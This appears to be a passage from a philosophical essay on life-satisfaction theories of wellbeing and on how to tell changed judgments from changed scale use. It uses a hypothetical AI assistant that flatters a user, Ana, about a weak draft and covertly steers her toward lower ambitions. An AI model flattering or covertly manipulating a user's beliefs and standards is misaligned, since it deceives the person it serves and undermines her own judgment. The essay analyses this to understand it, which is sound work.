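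A rough correction for the random variation is to divide the correlations across years by the correlation within the hour:

0.40 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.65

0.50 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.81

If the random part is about as large every year, the stable parts correlate at between 0.65 and 0.81 over several years. That is high, considering that some people will have married, retired or fallen ill in that time.

Random variation in people's answers matters too. Suppose answers on a 0 to 10 scale have a standard deviation of 2 points. With a correlation of 0.62, the same person's two answers would differ by about 1.4 points on average, even though only an interview came between them. A two-point rise from one user would therefore be weak evidence that anything about her had changed, but an average rise of two points among thousands of users would be hard to attribute to chance.

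People could give stable answers without remembering a judgment if they reached a new one each time from the same considerations. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 today and again next year will get the same result even if they have forgotten the first answer. Robinson and Klein describe a study in which people listed what they had thought about while rating their lives. A third mentioned family, 26% mentioned friends and 12% mentioned health, and they tended to mention the things they considered most important. Satisfaction with family was much more closely related to life satisfaction among those who had thought about family (0.44) than among those who hadn't (0.12). If what matters most to people is also what comes to mind, and it changes slowly, then judgments they make on the spot will be fairly stable. A cheerful temperament or a lasting habit of using the top of the scale could also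 make them stable.

Robinson and Klein expect that people use a mixture of methods, and suggest timing their answers to find out more. If people had to work out their overall satisfaction from its parts, rating their job or marriage first should make them quicker to rate their lives. Robinson and Klein also discuss the idea that each person has a usual range of scores rather than a single usual score.

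The evidence fits a similar view of the judgment itself. Most people seem to have a rough standing opinion, such as "pretty good" or "not what I hoped", or at least settled concerns from which they would quickly form one. They choose the exact number when asked, and the circumstances can influence their choice. This would explain why politics could move the average by half a rung, and why people give similar ratings year after year. It also allows for someone like Timmy, who has no opinion at all.

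Suppose Ana's standing opinion in January was that her life was decent but disappointing in places, which fit any number from 5 to 7. Then neither her 5 nor her later 7 misstated it. If her assistant only influenced which of these numbers she picked, a theorist who identifies wellbeing with the standing opinion would say the influence changed only her report. A theorist who counts each momentary judgment would say she was slightly better off while answering. A change from 3 to 9 would be different, because no single rough opinion fits both numbers.

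### Saying it and coming to believe it

A judgment can exist before the report, but being asked can also create a judgment, or at least preserve one. Robinson and Klein connect the idea that people recall an earlier judgment with Fazio's (1995) research on attitudes. Someone new to coffee has to think about whether she likes it, while a regular drinker just knows. After six months of regular questions, Ana may know that she is "a 7" in the same way. If the assistant partly influenced her first few 7s, it has influenced an opinion that she will keep.

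There is some evidence that previous surveys affect later answers. *Stable traits but unstable measures?* uses a large British household survey in which chance partly determined how much interview experience people had by a given date. That experience affected their reported life satisfaction. It may have changed their judgments, but practice might also make people more candid or change how they use the scale.

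Some philosophers think that stating an attitude and having it are connected more closely than cause and effect. Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), develops Gareth Evans's observation that people say what they believe by considering the world rather than their own minds. If someone asks whether you think it will rain, for example, you look at the sky and make up your mind about the rain. Moran calls such a statement an avowal, and contrasts it with a report of what you have discovered about yourself, as a patient might learn from a therapist that she resents her brother. An avowal is more like a decision than a discovery, so a person who sincerely avows a belief normally has it.

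On this view, Ana answers the life-satisfaction question by considering her job, her novel and her friends, not by searching her mind for a number, and she settles the matter by saying that she is satisfied. If she was undecided before, her answer only partly creates the judgment it expresses, because an avowal can fail to last. If she says on Sunday that she is satisfied and on Monday is wondering again where her life went wrong, we might doubt that she had really made up her mind.

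Ana's polite answer isn't an avowal, because avowals have to be sincere. If she thinks her life is a 5, her fondness for the assistant gives her a reason to type 7 but no reason to think her life is going well. Moran's account therefore supports the ordinary view that a polite lie doesn't change her judgment.

The case changes if Ana has no view beforehand. She might type 7 without considering her life at all, as people say "fine, thanks" to a colleague. She wouldn't be making a judgment, so the influence would still affect only her report. Or she might consider her life, find that it could reasonably be a 5 or a 7, and lean toward 7 because she feels warmly toward the assistant. If she then sincerely accepts that number, courtesy has helped form her judgment, and the basic life satisfaction theory implies that she is better off. An observer couldn't tell these two cases apart.

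A polite lie can also become sincere later. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had students spend an hour on very dull tasks, then paid some of them to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards, the students rated how enjoyable they had found the tasks, from −5 to +5. The average rating was 1.35 among those paid $1 to lie, −0.05 among those paid $20, and −0.45 among those who hadn't lied. The researchers argued that $20 was reason enough to lie, while students who had lied for $1 reduced their discomfort by coming to believe what they had said.

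That explanation is now in some doubt. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) organized a replication of a related experiment in 39 laboratories, with almost 5,000 participants who wrote essays against their own opinions. People who felt free to refuse should have changed their minds more than those who felt they had to write, but they didn't. Both groups did end up more favorable to the position they had defended than people who had written about something else, so arguing for a view may be persuasive in itself. Typing a 7 involves no arguing, so the effect on Ana would presumably be weaker, unless the assistant asked her to explain what was going so well.

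Another line of research is closer to Ana's situation. In "Saying Is Believing" (1978), Higgins and Rholes gave students an ambiguous description of a man and asked them to describe him to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. The students slanted their descriptions to suit the listener, and their own impressions of the man later moved in the same direction. This didn't happen to students who knew the listener's opinion but never wrote a description. Ana's life can also be described in more than one way, and she is describing it to a listener she would like to please.

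The reason for the slant seems to matter, however. Echterhoff and colleagues (2008) found that people's memories followed their slanted descriptions when they were trying to reach a shared view with the listener, but not when they had an ulterior purpose, such as earning a reward. If Ana types 7 only because she knows her answer counts toward the assistant's score, she will probably go on thinking her life is a 5. She is more likely to come to believe the 7 if she sees the assistant as someone who understands her life and she wants the two of them to agree about it.

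None of these experiments measured people's satisfaction with their lives, so it is uncertain how far a weekly 7 would change Ana's mind. Someone unconnected with the assistant could test this by asking her in private now and then. If she kept answering 5, the 7s would be only politeness. If her private answers slowly rose to 7, she would have talked herself into a better opinion of her life. On the basic life satisfaction theory, a habit that at first changed only her reports would then have made her better off.

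## Whether a judgment produced by manipulation still counts

By June, Ana's AI assistant may have led her to sincerely think that her life is going well. On the basic life satisfaction theory, she is better off because she has that judgment, whatever caused it. L. W. Sumner disagrees. He holds that wellbeing consists in authentic happiness, and that a person's satisfaction with her life is authentic only if it is informed and autonomous. On his view, two people could be equally satisfied with similar lives but differ in wellbeing because someone had deceived or indoctrinated one of them.

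### The deceived businessman

A businessman dies content, believing that his family loves him, his town respects him and his company is sound. In fact his wife has been unfaithful, his children were nice to him so they could borrow the car, and his neighbors feigned respect because he gave to charity. His partner has been embezzling from the company, which will soon go bankrupt. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, explains that cases like this led Sumner to his information condition. A hedonist must say that the man's life went very well, and Sumner finds that unconvincing.

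A person meets the condition if no further information about the parts of her life that clearly matter to her would change how she evaluates her life. Ana can meet it even if she is wrong about the age of her apartment building, but probably not if she is wrong about the quality of her novel.

In his 1992 article, Sumner argues from how people react when they discover a deception. Someone who learns that her achievements or her friends' affection were a sham is usually hurt and angry, which is hard to explain if she only cared about how things seemed. But he also thinks it would be "excessively puritanical" to say that reality is always better for people than illusion. For example, Mathison reports in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (2018) that when Sumner lost the religious faith he had held as a young man, he didn't conclude that his believing years had gone less well than he had thought.

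Sumner leaves it to each person to decide how much a deception matters. If the businessman learned the truth, he might call his whole life a farce, or he might say that he had been cheated but his life was great anyway, and Sumner would accept either answer. Likewise, whether Ana's 7 counts depends on what she would say if she learned that the praise for her draft was flattery. It doesn't count if she would call the spring a waste, but it does if she would say that she loved those evenings and never much needed a publisher.

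Suppose Ana would lower her judgment to 5 if she found out about the flattery. On Mathison's reading of Sumner, her wellbeing was 5 all along, so the flattery was a report-only influence even though it changed her judgment too. Oddly, this means that her wellbeing doesn't fall when she finds out and is miserable, because it was already that low. Mathison imagines the businessman telling his sad story to a bartender, who assures him that he is no worse off than before he found out.

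Mathison suggests that Sumner could count half of the difference. Ana's wellbeing would then be 6 while she was deceived and 5 afterwards, so both the deception and the discovery would make her worse off. That is more believable, but it is hard to see why the fraction should be a half and not a third.

Mathison also sees a conflict with Sumner's claim that nothing can affect a person's wellbeing without affecting her experience, since the businessman never experiences the deception. Sumner could reply that experience is necessary for wellbeing but not sufficient, so a pleasant experience may not count. But that reply doesn't help when the unknown fact is good news. Mathison describes an Olympic athlete, Tina, who finishes fourth and is pleased, not knowing that officials are about to disqualify the three people ahead of her for doping. If her wellbeing is what she would judge it to be with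 full information, she is already much better off because of something that hasn't affected her experience.

Petersen doubts that the businessman's case supports the condition. Suppose the businessman would rather not know about certain parts of his life, because the truth might spoil his happiness. Petersen guesses that more people would then hesitate to deny that his life was going well. Perhaps they would, but not wanting to know something is different from not minding it. A man may leave a letter from the hospital unopened because he would mind the news so much. Similarly, if Ana told her assistant in January that she wanted encouragement and no criticism, that doesn't settle how she would judge her life if she knew the draft was weak.

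### Real misery with a false cause

In Petersen's main counterexample to Sumner's theory, a stranger points a gun at your head and says he will kill you after counting to ten. You have never felt worse. At ten he walks away. The gun was a toy, but you don't find that out. If you had known, you would just have run. Your misery rested on a false belief about something that mattered a great deal to you, so it fails the information condition. Sumner's theory therefore seems to imply that you weren't badly off while he was counting, which is very hard to believe.

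Sumner's partial answer is that if you learned about the toy gun later, you could still say that those were the worst ten seconds of your life. Your informed judgment would be about how the seconds actually went for you, not how they would have gone if you had known. Petersen accepts that an informed victim could decide this, but objects that a victim who never learns the truth will never know whether she was badly off. None of us can rule out a hidden fact that would change our view of our lives, so on Sumner's theory none of us could be sure how well off we are now. That doesn't prove the theory false, but it is awkward for a theory that was supposed to take people's word about their own lives.

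Mathison thinks the condition should not apply to unhappiness. Romeo finds Juliet asleep, believes she is dead and kills himself. His grief seems just as bad for him as it would have been if she had died. Dropping the condition for unhappiness accounts for this, but it weakens the case for keeping it for happiness. Sumner justified the condition on the grounds that a deceived person isn't evaluating her actual life, and that is as true of Romeo as of the businessman. According to Mathison, Sumner now thinks that ill-being, the negative counterpart of wellbeing, is more complicated than his 1996 book allowed.

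Suppose the assistant falsely told Ana that her friends laughed at her behind her back, and her life-satisfaction rating fell from 5 to 2. If uninformed judgments never count, that lie changed only her report and did her no harm. A developer who wanted to disregard uninformed judgments would do better to disregard only the favorable ones, so that Ana's lower rating would still count.

Even then, disregarding such judgments completely may be too strict. In another of Petersen's cases, you have time to visit only one of two dying acquaintances. The first would be very happy to see you because he would think you liked him. You don't, and if he knew you had come only to ease your conscience, he would say the visit had done him no good. The second knows why you would be coming and would be slightly cheered. Sumner also believes that wellbeing alone matters morally, so he would have to say that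 only the second man's small gain counts in favor of a visit.

Petersen thinks the first man's happiness should count too. Sumner could allow this by giving up the view that only wellbeing matters. He could also say that uninformed happiness adds to wellbeing, but less than informed happiness does. Happiness would then no longer have to be informed to count towards wellbeing. With that change, Ana's evenings with her weak draft would have done her some good.

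### Changing her mind about the spring

Suppose Ana learns in July that her draft is weak and decides the spring was a waste. Ten years later she knows the same facts but cares less about success, and she thinks she was lucky to have had such happy evenings. Both judgments are informed, and both are her own. Petersen asks which of them has authority over how well off she was in the spring, and finds no answer in Sumner's theory.

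We could always use Ana's latest judgment. Then her wellbeing in the spring could change each time she looks back on it, for as long as she lives. Or we could use the judgment she would have made in the spring, by the standards she held then, if she had known the truth. This would give a fixed answer, and it is close to how Mathison reads Sumner. But it relies on a judgment that Ana never made, which was also the problem with asking how an unreflective person would judge his life. It also relies on her standards in the spring, when the assistant may already have been changing them.

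### Standards that are not the person's own

Requiring a judgment to be informed isn't enough to discount the rise in Ana's rating that came from her conversations about gratitude. She has her facts right and would still answer 7 if she learned more about her job, her novel and her friends. If something is wrong with her judgment, it is how she came to expect less.

Sumner's autonomy condition deals with such cases. He introduced it in response to Amartya Sen's examples of people who are content with very little, such as a beggar without hope or a housewife whose husband dominates her. Sumner suspects that indoctrination or exploitation has lowered their standards. In a passage that Petersen quotes, he objects that these people never had a chance to develop their own values, not that the values they hold are wrong.

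A person can waive the information condition but not the autonomy condition. If the businessman says he doesn't mind having been wrong about his family, Sumner takes his word for it. But a woman who says she doesn't mind having been indoctrinated may be saying so because of the indoctrination.

Sumner told Mathison that when a person isn't autonomous, her level of wellbeing is undefined, rather than lower than she thinks. We can replace an uninformed judgment with the one she would make if she knew more. But if she isn't autonomous, she has no standards of her own to judge by, and no one else has the authority to judge for her. Mathison objects that Sumner himself requires a theory of wellbeing to give everyone a level in every situation.

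Feldman's alternative is to count non-autonomous happiness for less. Mathison points out that discounting unhappiness in the same way gives absurd results. A cult leader has persuaded George that life is nasty and the world is about to end. If George's misery counts for less because he got it from the cult, the cult's manipulation has left him better off than he thinks.

If Ana's assistant has deprived her of standards of her own, Sumner has to say that she had a level of wellbeing in January and has none in June. This wouldn't be a report-only influence, since it hasn't left her wellbeing as it was, and a developer couldn't correct for it by subtracting two points. But Ana does have earlier standards that were presumably her own, which Sen's housewife may lack, and someone could ask how Ana's life in June measures up to them. However, people sometimes have good reasons to change their standards,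 and this method would ignore every such change.

### Would she have resisted?

Everybody gets their values partly from other people, so a theorist needs a way to distinguish indoctrination from an ordinary upbringing. Sumner doesn't settle on one, though Hawkins says in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* that he finds the philosopher John Christman's approach the most promising.

Christman's test concerns how a person came to have a value or desire. Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, lists its four conditions. First, the person did not resist the desire's development while aware of it, or would not have resisted if she had been aware. Second, her lack of resistance was not due to anything that limited her ability to reflect. Third, her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception. Fourth, she is minimally rational about the desire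 now, with no obvious conflicts among her desires that seriously affect what she does. In later work, Christman asks instead whether she feels alienated from the value, given how she acquired it.

Hawkins gives an example from Deepa Mehta's film *Water* (2005) in which learning where a value came from is enough to change someone's mind. Shakuntala is a Hindu widow in the 1930s who lives in poverty in a home for widows, as her religion seems to require. A young man remarks that families invented the rules to avoid the expense of feeding and caring for widows. She is shocked, and by the end of the film she is helping a seven-year-old widow to escape.

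Other people would pass Christman's test when they seemingly shouldn't. Hawkins imagines a wife who is often lonely and goes hungry so that the men in her family can eat as they wish. Her loving parents forbade her to speak to a neighboring group that had different ideas about women, and sent her to a school that taught obedience daily and severely punished girls who thought for themselves. Christman and Sumner would both call this upbringing oppressive. But the girl trusted her parents and had never learned to value open inquiry, so even if she had reflected on her education, she would have seen nothing to resist. Learning how other women live is unlikely to change her mind now, because she thinks such lives are wrong for a woman.

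Ana began using her assistant as an adult, and she may already dislike a machine managing her opinions. Christman's test is more useful for her than for the wife, because she has values that would lead her to resist. It would be less useful for someone who had confided in an assistant since age six.

### Celie's view of herself

Hawkins calls the wider difficulty the horizon problem. People can be unable to appreciate how bad their lives are, or how much better they could be, and not always because they lack facts. Her main example is Celie, from Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple*. Celie's stepfather abuses her and forces her to marry a man who beats her and tells her she is stupid and ugly. She isn't satisfied with this life, and she desperately wants the beatings to stop. But Hawkins thinks she probably rates it much higher than she should, because she has come to believe that someone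 like her can't expect much more. She leaves her husband only after years of marriage and the example of two women who don't put up with such treatment.

Knowing that she isn't stupid and has a talent for sewing might help Celie. But a low sense of one's own worth is partly a feeling, and Hawkins notes that it often persists even when people know the facts. Talented people can spend years in therapy without losing it.

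The autonomy condition also fits Celie's case poorly. Sumner is concerned with values that other people have imposed on someone, such as a belief that wives should obey their husbands. Celie probably has no such views about women in general, but her opinion of herself has been damaged.

Christman's test might still exclude that opinion if an earlier Celie would have resisted it on seeing that it came from years of abuse. To avoid this problem, Hawkins adapts the story of Quoyle, from Annie Proulx's *The Shipping News*, leaving out the abuse in his childhood. This Quoyle is awkward, shy and by nature unusually sensitive to rejection. His parents admire handsome, assertive people, and he adopts their ideal to win their approval. He keeps failing to live up to it and ends up thinking so little of himself that he could easily put up with a wife who insults him and steals from him. Nobody has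 indoctrinated or exploited him, and another child in the same family might have been fine. His low opinion of himself comes partly from his own character, so it seems authentically his.

Sumner could add a third condition, that a person's judgment counts only if she has enough self-esteem. But it is hard to decide how much is enough. According to Hawkins, we mostly decide that someone's self-esteem is too low by judging her choices to be bad for her. That relies on our own view of what is good for her, which the theory was supposed to leave to her.

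Hawkins would give up part of that authority. She proposes that a life can be good for someone only if she would appreciate it while living it, but that it can be bad for her even if she can't see this. Her proposal fits Celie well, and also the hungry wife, who can't see the appeal of a healthier and freer life now but would presumably enjoy it if she were living it with values to match. It helps less with Ana, who appreciates her contented life in June but might also have appreciated running a firm. We would still need some way to compare the two lives.

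Celie's case suggests a kind of influence that a developer could miss. Suppose Ana's assistant responds to her self-doubt in ways that gradually confirm it, but never praises a modest life or discourages her ambition. By June she thinks a 7 is a fair score for her life, because someone of her abilities could have hoped for so little. Her satisfaction would be sincere, but it would come from a lower opinion of herself.

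### An explanation that has to stay hidden

Colburn objects that Christman gives a list of conditions without explaining why a desire's history should matter. Colburn's own test is whether a person could know the true explanation of her preference. He uses it to decide which preferences it is good for people to satisfy, but it can also apply to the standards they use to judge their lives.

He calls an explanation of a person's preference covert if she doesn't believe all the facts that produced the preference, and they couldn't have produced it if she had. A preference is inauthentic if it has a covert explanation and authentic otherwise.

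To illustrate this, Colburn uses the story of a New Jersey cinema that flashed advertisements for ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice. The man behind the story later admitted that he had faked the evidence. But suppose the advertisements had worked, and someone told a member of the audience that they were why she wanted ice cream. She might stop wanting it. She might go on wanting it but disown the desire, as a reluctant smoker disowns a craving. Or she might have good reasons for wanting ice cream, in which case Colburn says the advertisements probably weren't the real explanation.

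Not knowing where a preference came from doesn't by itself make it inauthentic. You might wake up wanting to climb Ben Nevis without realizing that the desire came from a photograph you saw last week. If you found out, you would still want to climb it. Colburn also sees nothing wrong, in general, with deliberately adjusting one's ambitions to suit one's talents or circumstances. The fox in Aesop's fable is different, because he decides the grapes are sour only after failing to reach them, and he couldn't go on believing it if he admitted why he did.

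Colburn thinks covert explanations matter because a person's perspective has authority over what is good for her. That authority is undermined when the reasons she gives, however sincerely, aren't the real ones. A life satisfaction theorist has good reason to adopt his test, since the theory relies on the same authority.

It doesn't solve Hawkins's cases, though. The hungry wife can know all about her school and be grateful for it. Celie can know that her husband taught her to despise herself and still think he was right.

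### Three ways to want less

Here are three ways Ana could have given up her plan to run a firm. In each, she has her facts right about her job, her novel and her friends, and by June she sincerely judges her life to be a 7.

In the first version, Ana told the assistant in January that the plan was making her miserable and asked for help to stop minding about it. She knew what the conversations were for, so they pass Christman's test and Colburn's. But by Hawkins's argument, if she wanted to give up the plan because she thought herself worthless, her request doesn't show that giving it up was good for her. Colburn also allows that deliberately adjusting one's ambitions can be troubling if the circumstances that limit them are unjust, for example if banks wouldn't lend to women.

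In the second version, the assistant told Ana openly that it thought her plan was a mistake and explained why. She thought over its reasons and agreed. Her view passes both tests if those reasons are really why she changed her mind. But an open argument can be one-sided. If Ana would return to her plan after hearing about people like her who had built successful firms, her judgment fails the information condition, even though the assistant never hid its aim.

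In the third version, the assistant steered Ana without her knowledge, in a way she would have resisted in January if she had noticed it. Its training had favored the conversations about gratitude, but Ana believes she outgrew her ambition by herself. Whether her judgment counts may now depend on what she would do if someone told her about the steering.

| How Ana came to want less | Information condition | Christman's 1991 test | Colburn's test |
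|---|---|---|---|
| She asked for help | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Open persuasion with a fair argument | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Hidden steering, and she would change her mind if she knew | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Hidden steering, and she would keep her view if she knew | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The last row is the hardest to judge. Ana learns how the assistant influenced her, shrugs, and says that comparing herself with her university friends never did her any good. Colburn would take this as a sign that her view is explained by her own reasons and not by the steering. That inference is plausible for ice cream, which most people already liked. But Ana may have got her reasons from the same conversations. The steering would then be part of the explanation, and her view would still pass, because she can know the whole explanation and still hold it. Her view would be more likely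 to pass if the assistant had given her convincing reasons than if it had only changed how she felt.

A judgment produced by manipulation may still count. A teacher can secretly plan to make a student love opera, and the student may be glad when she finds out. Christman's 1991 test would exclude Ana's new view because she would have resisted it in January, even though she now has good reasons to welcome the change. His later version would accept the view if she doesn't feel alienated from it. But if the test is how she feels in June, the assistant may also have influenced that feeling.

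In all four rows, Ana's report and her judgment are both 7. A basic life satisfaction theorist would say she gained two points each time. Someone who accepts Sumner's conditions would say only some of these judgments count toward her wellbeing, and would need to know what happened between January and June to tell which. Asking about her satisfaction more often wouldn't help. Asking for her reasons wouldn't be enough either, because if the steering was covert, the reasons she sincerely gives aren't the real explanation.

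The developer could learn how the assistant had influenced her from records of the conversations and of what the training process rewarded. Those records wouldn't show how she would react to knowing about it, so someone could tell her and ask the life-satisfaction question again. If she then answered 4, she might have changed her mind about her life or might just be angry with the company, so it would be worth asking again after a few weeks.

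## Telling changed standards from changed use of the scale

Whether Ana's new judgment is informed and her own matters only if she has a new judgment. Two short formulas separate a change in her standards, which on the basic life satisfaction theory can change her wellbeing, from a change in her scale use, which can't:

judgment = g(life, standards)

report = f(judgment)

The function g describes how a person compares their life with their standards, and f describes how they use the scale to report the result. Suppose Tom answers 6 one year and 8 the next, though nothing in his life has changed. For simplicity, his life and his standard are each scored out of 100, and his judgment is 50 plus his life score minus his standard score.

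| | Life | Standard | Judgment | How he gets his answer | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60 | 50 | 60 | Divides by 10 | 6 |
| Second year, lower standard | 60 | 30 | 80 | Divides by 10 | 8 |
| Second year, new scale use | 60 | 50 | 60 | Divides by 10, adds 2 | 8 |

Tom may have given a higher score the second time because he has come to expect less and so thinks better of his life. Or he may think no better of it than before and just give the same opinion a higher number. Researchers see only his two scores, so they can't tell which happened.

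Economists have the same difficulty with whole countries. Over decades of economic growth, average life satisfaction has hardly risen in many of them, a pattern known as the Easterlin paradox. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, set out two explanations. According to the first, the hedonic treadmill, people's aspirations rise with their incomes, so they are no more satisfied than before. According to the second, rescaling, people are more satisfied but have become tougher graders. If h is satisfaction itself, the explanations differ in where aspirations enter:

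treadmill: report = f(h(income, aspirations))

rescaling: report = f(h(income), aspirations)

Prati and Senik call the two "observationally equivalent" and say that no study has definitively separated them.

Prati and Senik's distinction isn't quite the one between Tom's two cases, because they treat satisfaction as something people feel. Suppose a woman's days have become more pleasant, but she judges her life no better because she now expects more. Prati and Senik would say that her satisfaction has risen and her scale has changed, and a hedonist would say that she is better off. A life satisfaction theorist would say that her unchanged answer is correct.

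### The best possible life for you

The top of Cantril's ladder is "the best possible life for you". Deaton, whom Prati and Senik quote, called this "a shifting standard that will move upwards with rising living standards". A change in a person's idea of the best possible life changes both a standard for judging her life and the meaning of the rungs.

Prati and Senik describe such changes with two numbers:

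report = (satisfaction − k) ÷ d

Here k is how far the bottom of the scale has moved up, and d is the scale's length relative to its original length. At the start k is 0 and d is 1, so someone whose satisfaction is 8 answers 8. If the best possible life improves enough to make the scale a tenth longer, she answers 8 ÷ 1.1, or about 7.3. If instead both ends of the scale move up by 2, she answers 6.

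A forum post, *Shifts in subjective well being scales*, describes a more dramatic hypothetical case. Someone who has always rated themselves 8 out of 10 has an experience that convinces them life can be far better than they had thought. They now consider themselves an 8 out of 50, though they don't think their life has become worse. On a ten-point scale, that would be less than 2.

The same thing can happen in reverse. Suppose Ana used to think that the best possible life for her included her own firm and a shelf of published novels. After months of conversation, she thinks that the best someone like her can have is a secure job and quiet evenings. Her life is now much nearer the top of the ladder, though she might find that depressing. Her judgment has become more favorable if it is about how close she has come to the best life open to her, but it may not have changed if it is about whether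 she has a good life.

The life-satisfaction question should have less of this problem, because "completely satisfied" doesn't describe a particular life. But people may still have the ladder in mind when they answer it. In the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of 22 countries, interviewers tell respondents to keep thinking about the ladder when they answer the satisfaction question, according to *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025).

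Nilsson and colleagues found that many people don't aim for the top of the scale, so redefining the top doesn't have to change what a person would settle for. Someone who would be content with an 8 could change her mind about what a 10 is like without changing what would make her content.

### Response shift

Health researchers meet this problem when patients' ratings improve but their illnesses don't. They call it response shift, and Sprangers and Schwartz (1999) divided it into three kinds. Suppose a keen hiker with arthritis rates her quality of life at 5, and a year later at 7, though her knees are no better. She may have changed her internal standards, for instance by saving the low numbers for people in worse pain (recalibration). She may have changed her priorities, and now care less about hiking and more about her choir (reprioritization). Or she may have changed her idea of quality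 of life, which once meant physical fitness to her and now includes friendship (reconceptualization).

Theories of wellbeing disagree about which of these are real improvements:

| | Recalibration | Reprioritization | Reconceptualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic life satisfaction theory | Only if her judgment changes too | Yes, if she now judges her life more favorably | Yes, if she evaluates her life differently; no, if she only reads the question differently |
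| Hedonism | Only if she feels better | Only if she feels better | Only if she feels better |
| Desire theory | No, unless her desires change | Yes, if she now has more of what she most wants | Only if her desires change too |
| Objective-list theory | No, apart from any pleasure or self-knowledge it brings | The same | The same |

Sumner would add that the hiker's new judgment must be informed and her own. Many desire theorists would also want to know how she came to care less about hiking.

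Recalibration is awkward for a life satisfaction theorist because "internal standards" can mean two things. If the hiker compares herself with people who can't walk, she may come to think her life is going well, or she may keep the same view of her life and give it a higher number. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, in *Are They Really That Happy?* (2008), object more broadly that the definition of response shift combines true adaptation with measurement error. Someone who becomes disabled may really be happier if she learns to value spiritual pursuits more than physical ones, but not if she only reads "70 out of 100" differently.

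### Patients who rate their own illness highly

People with a chronic illness usually rate life with it more favorably than healthy people do. Lacey and colleagues asked whether patients were just using higher numbers on the scale. They used an online panel to recruit 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither. Everyone rated 25 conditions, from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down, on a scale from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). They then ranked the conditions by each person's ratings and let the person revise the ratings.

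Patients gave the whole list about the same average rating as healthy people did, and used about the same range of numbers. Both groups of patients rated and ranked their own illness more favorably than healthy people did, but not each other's. People with diabetes, for example, gave lung disease 54.8, and healthy people gave it 54.4. If patients were only more generous in their ratings, they should have given higher numbers to everything, and their own illness should have kept its place in the ranking.

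Healthy people rated their own quality of life at 82.7, people with diabetes at 78.5 and people with lung disease at 73.0. So illness seemed to lower quality of life, but by less than healthy people imagined.

This is good evidence against a general change in scale use, but weaker evidence against a change that affects only how people rate their own condition. A patient who rated her illness by what someone in her situation could expect, and rated everything else as before, would also move it up the ranking. Lacey and colleagues cite a study in which people seem to have done something similar. Older adults rated their health higher when the top of the scale was perfect health "for someone your age" than when it was perfect health for a 20-year-old. When the question said only "perfect health", they apparently assumed it meant for someone their age.

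The ranking method therefore has to assume that a change in how a person uses the scale affects all of their ratings alike. Ana could rate her own life and a list of imaginary lives in January and again in June. If every rating rose by two points, she probably started giving higher numbers for the same opinions or lowered her standards for everybody. If only her own life moved up the list, her opinion of it probably changed, unless she changed her use of the numbers only for herself.

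### Vignettes and dark circles

Another method is to ask people to rate the same imaginary person, described in a short text called a vignette. If Tom gives the person a 5 and his sister gives a 7, researchers can use the difference to translate his answers about himself into her scale. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues, who proposed this method in 2004, assumed that people use the numbers in the same way for themselves as for the person in the vignette, and that everyone understands the vignette in the same way, apart from random error.

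Deaton doubted the second assumption. Readers may differ in how much they sympathize with the imaginary person, and may fill in missing details from their own lives. A further problem for a life satisfaction theorist is that an adjustment based on the vignette might discard a real change in judgment. Suppose the vignette describes a woman who once hoped to run a business and now works for somebody else. Ana will rate this woman higher in June than in January whether Ana has lowered her standards or only become a more generous grader. The adjustment would remove the rise in Ana's own answer in both cases.

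In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) avoid some of these problems by also asking about things that have nothing to do with wellbeing. They showed people circles in different shades of gray and asked how dark each was, on a slider from 0 to 100. They also asked how curvy some lines were and how large a region was on the map of an imaginary continent. A person's standards for a good life shouldn't affect how dark a circle looks, so if one person gives all the circles higher numbers than another, they probably differ in scale use, or possibly in the brightness of their screens.

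The main sample had 3,358 American online workers, who each answered nine visual questions like these and nine vignettes. People who gave higher numbers to the pictures also tended to give higher numbers for their own wellbeing, with a correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.39 for the vignettes. Perhaps people use numbers more similarly for vignettes and for their own lives, since both are about wellbeing. But if they imagined the people in the vignettes as being like themselves, the stronger correlation would partly reflect their own wellbeing rather than how they use the scale.

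Adjusting for scale use had little effect on how life satisfaction related to people's demographic characteristics, but it changed several results for anxiety. It mattered most for inequality in wellbeing, where allowing for both scale use and random error cut the variance of people's answers by more than half.

Suppose Ana uses the same slider, and her life satisfaction rises from 50 to 70 while her average rating for the circles rises from 50 to 60. If her scale use has changed by the same amount for everything, that change accounts for 10 of the 20 points. This calculation would be unreliable for one person, because Benjamin and colleagues found individual estimates noisy when people answered only a few such questions, but it would work better for the average of many users. Scale use can also change quite quickly. When the researchers asked again, typically seven weeks later, only about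 half of the variation in how high or low people generally rated things had persisted.

The method requires people to use numbers for circles much as they do for their lives. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the differences in scale use are common to all the kinds of question they asked, so the circles would miss a good deal of the variation. For example, if Ana has read that people with lives like hers mostly answer 7 or 8, she may change her life-satisfaction answer but has no reason to change her ratings of circles.

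The researchers also assume that people would rank the things they rate in the same order, and that a straight-line formula converts one person's numbers into another's. The straight line fits their data fairly well. They concede that the shared order may fail for life satisfaction, because people weigh the parts of life differently. It would fail even within Ana's own ratings if her priorities changed between January and June.

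### Asking people to remember

People can also compare their present and past lives on one scale. *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports* (Kaiser, 2022) uses a question that asks whether people are more satisfied with life than a year ago, less satisfied, or about the same. If someone says she is more satisfied but gives the same number as last year, she has probably changed how she uses the scale. Kaiser found that losing a job or a spouse affected scale use most. These changes were generally too small to reverse the estimated effect of an event or make it statistically insignificant.

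Prati and Senik instead ask people to rate their past satisfaction with a number, to estimate how much it has changed. Suppose Tom answers 8 this year. If he says he was at 6 a year ago, his satisfaction has gone up by two points. If he says he was at 8 a year ago, although he answered 6 at the time, the method implies that his satisfaction is the same and his use of the scale has changed.

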